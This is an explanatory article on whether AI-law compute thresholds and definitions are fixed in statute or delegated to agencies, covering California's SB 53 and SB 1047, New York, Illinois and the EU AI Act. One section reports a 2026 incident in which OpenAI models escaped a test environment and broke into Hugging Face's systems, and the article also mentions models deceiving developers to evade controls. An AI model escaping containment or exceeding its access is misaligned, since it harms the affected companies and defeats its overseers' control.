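# Fixing Technical Parameters of AI Law in Statute or Delegating Them to Agencies

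## What does it mean to fix a technical parameter in law or to delegate it?

Laws on artificial intelligence depend on technical parameters, which are the numbers, definitions and test methods that determine whom a law covers or what it requires. Examples include how much computing power makes a model advanced enough to regulate, which abilities count as dangerous, and which tests a developer has to run. A legislature can fix a parameter by writing it into a statute, and then only another statute can change it. Or it can delegate the parameter by giving a government agency the power to set and revise it.

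California and the European Union both write a computing threshold into their AI laws, but they differ on who can change it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, places duties on the developers of "frontier models", the most advanced general-purpose AI models. According to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, these are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). A state department must advise on the definition every year, but only the Legislature can change it. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. Above that figure, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and extra duties follow. The current text of the law, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, allows the European Commission, the EU's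 executive body, to amend the figure.

### Statutes, rules, orders and guidance

A legislature makes a statute and changes it by passing another one. An agency makes a rule, also called a regulation, under a power that a statute gives it. The rule binds the public, and the agency changes it by issuing a new rule. In the United States, the agency usually invites public comment first. A president or governor signs an executive order, which directs the agencies under that official and lasts until the official or a successor revokes it. Guidance is an agency's explanation of how it reads the law. It does not bind the public as a rule does, and the agency can replace it by publishing a new version. The Commission's guidelines on the scope of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are guidance.

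The EU AI Act is formally a "regulation", but it corresponds to an American statute because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, passed it as legislation. The closest EU counterpart to an American agency's rule is the delegated act, by which the Commission changes non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects.

An executive order can start work on AI safety regulations and standards, but it cannot amend SB 53. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September 2026 to develop safety regulations for AI. The order also convened a group of experts. The governor's office published their recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They include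 baseline standards that the state would set instead of the companies.

Several legal instruments often define one term together. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, identifies three parts of the definition in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order broadly described dangerous models, instructed the Department of Commerce to write precise technical conditions and keep them current, and set a placeholder of 10^26 operations until the department did so. A statute can work the same way, with the legislature writing a general definition and an agency writing a detailed one. The agency's definition can clarify the statute's but generally cannot override it.

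### Three kinds of technical parameter

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a duty or a presumption applies, such as California's 10^26.

A capability definition describes what a model can do. Executive Order 14110 covered models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, for example by making it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological or chemical weapons.

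A testing requirement specifies what a developer must examine and how. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess their models for dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose the tests and pass marks. The experts advising Newsom want independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. If California adopts that proposal, the legislature will have to specify the tests in statute or delegate the decision to an agency.

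### Why lawmakers count computing operations

Most of the argument so far has been about compute. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on numbers in the format that computers use for very large and very small quantities. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs a developer uses to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data.

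The total is easy to confuse with a computer's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the NVIDIA A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one chip would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, and 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold in a little over five weeks and California's in about a year. Real training runs would take longer because chips run below their rated speed.

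A threshold also needs a rule for what to count, because two laws with the same number can cover different models if they count different stages of training. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which refine a working model. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the large first run. In 2024 fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, and downstream developers might repeat it many times on the same model.

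Lawmakers chose compute for practical reasons. It is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as the companies that rent out the chips can check it. It also tracks cost, which keeps small firms out of the law's reach. Most importantly, a developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites the AI Act's reasoning that training takes so much planning that a provider should know in advance whether its model will exceed the threshold.

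But compute matters to lawmakers only because it is supposed to indicate risk. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer errors in predicting their data, and models that predict better tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people will rely on it, so its failures can do more harm. Either link, from compute to capability or from capability to risk, can fail. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. And a broadly capable model may be fairly harmless while a narrow one is dangerous. Executive Order 14110 allowed for this by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

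*Legal Considerations* warns that a definition based on a proxy for a proxy is especially likely to drift from its purpose. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, so they recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection, which then determines the safeguards each model needs. The AI Act largely works this way. A provider whose model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as subject to these duties if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. SB 53 has no such provision, so California cannot designate models that its threshold wrongly excludes.

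### The range from fixed to delegated

Between a number that only a legislature can touch and a blank for an agency to fill lie several intermediate designs. From most to least fixed, they are:

- A number in the statute. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by its toll: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law's yearly review does not extend to that definition.
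- A number in the statute, plus advice to the legislature. SB 53 treats its 10^26 figure this way. From January 2027 the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update the definition of a frontier model.
- A number that an agency may change. The AI Act's 10^25 is the leading example. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold to apply from 2027.
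- A general term that an agency must define. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described a proposed ballot measure under which a new state commission would regulate companies whose AI systems exceed a "commission-defined capability threshold".
- A pointer to an outside standard. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. The bodies that write those standards can revise them without any action by a legislature or agency. (If a law cites one dated edition, the pointer is about as fixed as a number.)

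A single law can combine several of these designs, as SB 53 does, so calling a whole statute "fixed" or "delegated" is not very informative. A bill can also become more fixed or more delegated before it passes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by rule, according to a California Assembly analysis.

How much a law delegates matters as much as whether it delegates at all. SB 1047 would have let the agency change the compute thresholds but not the separate requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train. Executive Order 14110 let the Department of Commerce choose all the technical conditions. If compute stopped tracking capability, an agency with SB 1047's power could only set a different amount of compute, while the department could have replaced compute with another measure.

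### Staleness and reversal

Two things can go wrong with a parameter after lawmakers choose it. One is staleness, which occurs when a fixed parameter serves its original purpose less well because the technology has changed. This can happen without anyone making a decision. The other is reversal, which occurs when a later government deliberately weakens or removes the parameter.

An outdated threshold can cover too few models. Under SB 53, a model below 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", however capable it is. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported outside estimates that only a few models had passed 10^26 and expected other major laboratories to pass it soon. It also warned that efficiency gains could let developers build more capable, riskier models below the threshold. Fourteen months later Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed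 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations.

An outdated threshold can also begin to cover ordinary models when it was meant to single out exceptional ones. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 30 models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold by June 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months.

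A fixed threshold can cover too little and too much at the same time. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, summarises a 2025 report to the governor as finding fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad, because they may miss risky small models while burdening harmless large ones. The drafts of SB 1047 addressed one error at a time. A May 2024 version added models that could be expected to match the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which kept the bill from covering too little. The final version dropped that clause and added the $100 million cost test, which kept the bill from covering too much as computing became cheaper.

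Reversing a rule can also shrink or expand coverage. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended its reporting duties. A government could get much the same result less visibly by raising a threshold until no model reached it. Removing a parameter that exempts some developers expands coverage. For example, SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million, and without that figure, smaller developers would face them too.

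It is not always obvious whether raising a threshold corrects an outdated number or weakens a sound one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and letting providers rebut the presumption. To judge a proposed increase, one has to know what the threshold was for and which models the increase would exempt. A clause that lets an agency update a number quickly also lets a government hostile to the rule gut it just as quickly, unless the clause limits the direction of change or the grounds for it.

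*Legal Considerations* sets out the common view that statutes last longer and agency rules are easier to adapt. On this view, passing a statute takes more time and political effort, but the result has more democratic legitimacy and is better protected against challenge in court. An agency can act faster and has more technical expertise. This is plausible, and it can be checked against what legislatures and agencies have done.

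In the AI Act's short history, a delegated parameter has not changed faster than the statute itself. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, records that the law was published in July 2024 and that legislators amended it in 2026, about two years later. The 10^25 compute threshold was still in place after the amendment, although the Commission could have changed it without the legislators. As of April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and some EU governments had urged it to.

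## Who can change the definition of a frontier model in US state law?

In California, only the Legislature can change the definition of a frontier model. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put a state agency in charge of the compute threshold. The next year, early versions of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by rule which companies counted as large. Legislators removed that power in September 2025, the same month the bill became law, and asked a state department for yearly advice instead.

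### SB 1047 gave the threshold to an agency

The final version of SB 1047 kept a power to update its threshold, though commentators have disagreed about this. The text that both houses passed in August 2024, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required the agency to use that power.

Until 2027, the bill would have covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered a fine-tuned version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Government Operations Agency, the parent body of the state's technology department, would have had to issue regulations updating both compute figures. If it missed the deadline, the original figures would have stayed in force until it acted.

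The bill also directed the agency to aim its definition at models that pose a significant risk of causing or enabling "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous, the thresholds in federal law and guidance, and the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies.

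Its regulations would then have needed approval from a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community and specialists in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity. Legislative leaders would have picked the other four. Members could not have held a financial interest in any company the board regulated, but whoever appointed them could have dismissed them at any time.

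The agency could not change the $100 million cost floor, which was adjusted only in line with California's consumer price index. Because a model had to meet both the cost and compute thresholds, lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have added any model that cost less than $100 million to train. The agency could still have removed any number of models by raising the compute threshold, as long as the board agreed and the agency could reconcile the change with the bill's target.

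The floor would also have risen as computing became cheaper. Training with 10^26 operations costs $100 million when the market price is $1 per 10^18 operations. If the price halved, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to cost that much, and a compute threshold below that level would no longer affect which models were covered.

In the veto message, Newsom called adaptability "critical". The bill already included a yearly update, but the governor objected to the choice of measure, which the agency could not have changed. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the expensive ones.

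The experts whom Newsom then commissioned made the same point in their June 2025 report, urging policymakers to create mechanisms to update the numbers and "to change the metrics altogether".

### How SB 53 lost its rulemaking power

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, drew on that report when he rewrote SB 53 in July 2025. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents the rewritten bill as a disclosure requirement for the largest AI companies. The California Assembly analysis noted that the bill at that stage still let the Attorney General redefine a "large developer" by rule. This power was already narrower than the one the experts had advised, because it concerned only which developers counted as large.

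Amendments dated 5 September 2025 removed the power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing six days later, lists the other changes. The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments also removed independent audits, which were to begin in 2030, and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

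It is unclear who wanted the Attorney General's power removed. The committee says the whole package responds to "opposition concerns" but names nobody who asked for this change. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, likewise attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry in general.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter quoted by the committee, these three groups objected to the penalties, the whistleblower rules and the reporting schedule. The amendments had just made the bill's revenue test more generous, but the groups objected to having one at all, arguing that small companies can build risky models too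 and giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Anthropic supported the bill and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates".

The evidence supports the conclusion that industry pressure produced the package, but it doesn't show that any particular company or association asked legislators to remove the Attorney General's authority over the definition.

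### Whom SB 53 covers

The enacted law has three definitions, each building on the one before. The California Department of Technology reproduced them when it asked the public for comments.

A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. (A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.) The operation count includes the developer's later refinements, so a laboratory that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has trained a frontier model, although neither stage exceeds the threshold alone. SB 1047 had set a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

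A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and who has used or intends to use that much compute on it. Because intent counts, a company can qualify while training is still under way. On a plain reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not qualify, since it has not used 10^26 operations itself. The business groups wanted an explicit statement that the original developer has no duties for a model that an unaffiliated company has substantially modified.

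A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

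These duties apply to frontier models, so a company can owe them for one model and not for another. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. That gap matters more if developers can build highly capable models with less compute than the threshold.

### The yearly review

SB 53's update clause is section 22757.14 of California's Business and Professions Code. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must report to the Legislature on whether and how to update all three definitions. The department usually approves and oversees the state's own information technology projects. The clause does not require the Legislature to act on the advice.

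The department can, however, consider more kinds of definitions than SB 1047's agency could have. According to the Assembly committee, it may recommend definitions that go beyond compute and revenue, such as ones based on what a model can do. This follows the experts' advice about changing the metrics, except that the Legislature keeps the power to make the change.

The clause also differs from SB 1047's because its definition of "frontier model" is meant to apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", whereas SB 1047's was meant to apply to dangerous models. These groups can differ. Suppose the leading models of some future year use 10^28 operations, while older models at 10^26 can still help a novice make a weapon. SB 1047's standard would have been a reason to leave the threshold at 10^26. SB 53's wording gives the department a reason to recommend a higher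 one, although the department must also consider evidence relevant to the law's purposes, which include managing catastrophic risk.

In making its recommendations, the department must take five factors into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations on catastrophic risk
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
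- whether a developer can tell, before it starts to train or deploy a model, that the law will apply to it
- how simple it is to work out whether a model or developer is covered
- whether someone other than the developer can verify the answer

Lawmakers chose compute partly because it gives developers advance notice, is simple, and can be verified by outsiders. A capability test does badly on all three criteria. The law therefore permits the department to recommend a capability definition but also gives it several reasons not to recommend one.

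Under the first factor, if a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department "shall align" with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. The department may consider federal guidance, but guidance does not trigger this duty. The duty applies to the department's advice, so a new federal definition would not by itself change California's statute (unless Congress displaced the state law altogether). The department could also depart from a federal definition that conflicts with the purposes of SB 53. For example, if a federal rule set the threshold so high that no existing model reached it, the department could reasonably conclude that recommending the same threshold would defeat the point of the law.

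SB 53 left one rulemaking power in place. The Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as an acceptable equivalent to the state's requirements if they are at least as strict and address catastrophic risk. The office cannot use this power to change who the law covers.

The California Department of Technology took public comments until 1 June 2026 and held information sessions on how to submit them. The department's entry in the state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a due date every January from 2027, with no end date.

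### The November 2026 recommendations

The state first published a different set of recommendations, in a report by the Government Operations Agency that Newsom released on 18 November 2026. SB 1047 would have given this agency authority over the threshold. The report came out of Newsom's September executive order, which, according to Kuang, revived parts of the vetoed bill, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models.

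The report's main proposal on definitions is that a company investing heavily in AI research and development should count as a large frontier developer whatever its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, supports this in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of endorsements. In the same collection, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, welcomes the report's call for "fixing scoping in existing state laws". The governor's office chose these comments, so they are better evidence of what the report proposes than of whether its proposals are good.

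The case for a spending test is that a company with rich investors can train a very powerful model before it has much revenue. Under the present law, a developer with a 10^26-operation model and $400 million in revenue must publish little more than a description of the model.

The June 2025 report had warned about this, in a passage that the business groups quoted against SB 53. It also warned that tests based on company size could cover large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. SB 53 largely avoids that problem, because revenue matters only once a company has trained a frontier model. A spending test could still be hard to administer, because someone would have to decide what counts as AI research, and outsiders would need to see the accounts of companies that may not publish them.

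Other recommendations could make the definition of a frontier model less important. The Governor of California describes baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, wider incident reporting, authority to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. If the standards apply to every AI company, the 10^26 threshold will not determine who must meet them. An agency would presumably write the standards, so California could delegate the content of its safety rules while its Legislature keeps control of the definition in SB 53.

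### An incident that the law did not cover

The call for wider incident reporting followed a 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

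This is unsurprising, because a break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside the definition of a "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's internal parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify without hurting anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

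None of California's update clauses would have fixed the problem. Section 22757.14 requires advice on three definitions, and "critical safety incident" is not one of them. The Attorney General's abandoned power covered only the definition of a large developer. SB 1047's agency would have controlled the compute figures but not the bill's definition of a safety incident.

But that definition was broader from the start. It covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and developers had 72 hours to report them. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified, but the definition did not require anyone to be injured. Wiener told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that choosing the narrower law was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin,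 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

To change the 10^26 figure, add a spending test or widen the definition of an incident, the Legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it. The Legislature would also have to settle questions that the November report leaves open. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI points out that these include who selects and pays the independent organisations that would verify companies' safety.

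AVERI wants a special session so that legislators can start sooner. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. The Department of Technology's first report is due around the same time, so legislators could deal with the definitions in the same bill. They could also use that bill to give an agency the updating power they removed in 2025.

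### New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three laws, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) credits California's law, SB 53, with inspiring the other two.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, had passed both houses and was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision when California's Assembly committee compared it with SB 53 in September 2025. The two bills defined risks and critical incidents in similar ways. New York's was stricter on enforcement, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. But the committee said the RAISE Act lacked the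 "built-in opportunity for flexibility" that the Department of Technology's yearly review gave SB 53. As passed by the legislature, New York's definition was even more fixed than California's, since no official was responsible for telling legislators when it was out of date.

A definition fixed in statute is also harder to correct when several states have similar laws, because each legislature can amend only its own. If California adds a spending test or changes its compute threshold and New York and Illinois do not make the same change, the same company could be a large frontier developer in one state but not in another.

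## How do the EU and South Korea let regulators change the threshold?

The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's compute threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. By December 2026 the Commission had not used this power, although France, Germany, parts of the industry and the experts who drafted the safety chapter of its code of practice had all asked for a change. South Korea's statute contains no number and leaves the president to set the threshold by decree.

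### How Article 51 classifies a model

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in that category if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a 2025 paper by Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche for the think tank CERRE, notes that the Act explains the term as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as the leading models improve, even if nobody amends the law.

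The 10^25 figure only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. Pinsent Masons notes that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. Guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025 require the argument to rest on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, a company whose large training run produced a mediocre model could submit benchmark scores showing how far the model trails the leading ones. The word "exceptionally" suggests that few such arguments should succeed.

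Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model below the threshold: the number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts), the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results and the model's reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission may amend these criteria by delegated act too.

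The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. For most of the Act's first two years, no panel existed to raise an alert because the Commission appointed its members only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Meyers and colleagues point out that adding a model to the category is easier than removing one. They infer that legislators worried more about missing a dangerous model than about covering a harmless one.

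Under Article 51(3), as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. This duty is weak because it has no deadline and the Commission makes the first judgment about what is necessary.

The clause's two examples of relevant developments are algorithmic improvements, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it.

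The Commission may also add benchmarks and indicators, which gives it more freedom than California's SB 1047 would have given a state agency. It is less clear that the Commission could stop using compute as a measure altogether.

From the start, the European Commission expected to revise the figure. Its 2024 question-and-answer document, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, describes 10^25 as the threshold that the Act "initially" lays down. It adds that the set of covered models might change as the technology changes and as society adapts to more advanced models.

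### What a delegated act involves

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), one of the EU's founding treaties, allows legislators to let the Commission supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law through delegated acts. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power, and only legislators may decide the essential elements. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, cites settled case law on the same point.

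EU courts treat an element of a law as essential if it involves political choices that belong to the legislature. In 2018, after a challenge by the manufacturer Dyson, the EU's General Court annulled a delegated regulation on energy labels for vacuum cleaners. Legislators wanted the labels to reflect energy consumption during use, but the Commission's method tested the machines with an empty dust container. The court held that the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the law by choosing this method.

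The 10^25 figure is probably non-essential, because legislators invited the Commission to amend it and kept the underlying test of high-impact capabilities in the Act. A threshold of 10^30 would be harder to defend, because no model would reach it and the presumption would have no effect. A court could reasonably conclude that the Commission had undone a choice legislators made.

Article 97 of the Act sets out the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council, which then have three months to object. Either institution can extend that period by three months. Either can also block the act by objecting, but neither can amend it. If both tell the Commission early that they won't object, the act can take effect sooner.

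The Commission's power over the threshold runs for five years from 1 August 2024. At least nine months before the period ends, or by about the end of October 2028, the Commission must report on how it has used its delegated powers. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension at least three months before the period ends.

Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold at any time, but revocation does not cancel delegated acts already in force. If Parliament missed its chance to object to a new threshold, it could still stop the Commission from changing the number again, but restoring the old one would take legislation.

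A delegated act is not always much faster than a statute. The Commission proposed a set of amendments to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and they entered into force on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months later. The objection period for a delegated act can last six months by itself, and the drafting and consultation come before that. (The legislators did have an unusual reason to hurry in 2026, since they wanted to postpone duties that were due to start that August.)

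### Figures the Commission set by guidance

The July 2025 guidelines contain numbers that the Commission could set without waiting for objections. One helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The Act defines these models by their generality and the range of tasks they can perform, without giving a compute figure. The guidelines add an indicative figure of 10^23 operations for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video.

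In 2025, the Commission raised the figure tenfold, from the 10^22 suggested in its working paper to 10^23 in the final text, which was published the same year, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick.

According to Meyers and colleagues, the Commission chose 10^23 to capture models with at least a billion parameters, a size mentioned in one of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that precede its articles). The Commission conceded that compute is an imperfect proxy, but thought it was not feasible to list precisely which capabilities make a model general-purpose. A model above 10^23 is not automatically general-purpose. For example, one that can only transcribe speech would not qualify.

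The guidelines also set a threshold for companies that modify someone else's model. A company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. For example, if the original is a systemic-risk model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the modifier takes on the systemic-risk duties only if it uses more than 2 × 10^25. If the modifier cannot find out how much compute the original took, the limit is one third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model.

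The draft of this rule was aimed at future cases. Pinsent Masons reported that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, assumed no existing modification was large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties.

The Commission cannot use the guidelines to change the 10^25 figure, because that number is in the Act. Through them, it could only soften the threshold's effect, for example by accepting more arguments against the presumption.

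### The calls for a higher threshold

The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the code of practice criticised the threshold on the day the Commission published the code, in July 2025. Their statement appears with an online edition of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would owe the systemic-risk duties, because the Act's definition concerns capabilities at the frontier. They accepted that 10^25 might have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models, but cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years.

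They asked the Commission to use several tools:

- updating the threshold
- creating a fast and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption
- exploring thresholds based on capabilities or other factors besides compute
- stating in its enforcement priorities that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier

The last of these would have been another use of guidance.

The drafters had publicly suggested a figure of 10^26, according to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for the same figure, ideally before providers' duties began on 2 August 2025. It also proposed an optional capability test as an alternative to compute.

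The draft guidelines counted the compute used for modifications toward a model's total. The submission warned that a company with a model just below 10^25 FLOP might skip a minor safety modification to avoid crossing the threshold.

Meyers and colleagues also asked the AI Office to reconsider its use of compute thresholds, in work that Amazon and Microsoft supported. But part of their argument is a reason not to raise the threshold. They argue that developers can now "distil" a large model by using it to train a smaller one that performs comparably at a fraction of the cost. If so, a compute threshold misses capable models, and a higher one would miss more.

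According to Bertuzzi, the Commission responded by planning to brief the member states on an update at a meeting on 18 September 2025, and it preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify the EU's digital rules. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on systemic-risk criteria to a list of lower priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, the Commission had still not committed to an update.

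The threshold was still 10^25 in December 2026. By then the AI Office was enforcing the duties that depend on it. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The threshold does not appear in the published summaries of two meetings that November where it might have come up. The scientific panel discussed evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control, among other subjects. The AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, discussed industrial AI and national enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers called on the EU to check providers' claims about compute, arguing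 that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Changing the threshold will accomplish little if providers can misreport whether they exceed it.

### The case for leaving the figure alone

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have exempted some of the most capable models of 2026 from the presumption, including some of the Claude models in Kaplan's disclosure. These models could still have met the legal test of high-impact capabilities, but the Commission would have had to show that they did or designate them individually. The popular replacement of 10^26 therefore seems too high, even though so many models exceed 10^25 that it seems too low.

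Some critics thought that even the original number was too high. A post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), published days after negotiators agreed on the Act, said that only GPT-4 and perhaps two or three other models exceeded 10^25. It added that developers such as the French company Mistral were building smaller and more powerful models. By this reasoning, the threshold has improved as more models have crossed it.

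Covering too many models may also add only a modest burden. The code of practice calls for scrutiny in proportion to risk and allows simpler compliance for small companies. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk said that a developer that had demonstrated the safety of its largest model would have few specific tasks left for similar, smaller ones. But a company can't count on getting out of the category, since successful challenges are meant to be exceptional under the Act. Each additional model also takes up some of the AI Office's time, and the drafters of the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

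A stable number also helps developers plan their training runs. Bertuzzi described the dispute as a test of how adaptable regulation fits with legal predictability. By December 2026, enforcement had been under way for only four months, so the Commission had little experience of what the current threshold costs providers or which risks it covers.

These are good reasons not to adopt 10^26, but they do not explain why the Commission left the question open after making a review one of its priorities. It could have decided to keep 10^25 and published its reasons, which would have given providers more certainty than an unfinished review.

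### The 2026 amendment and its August 2027 deadline

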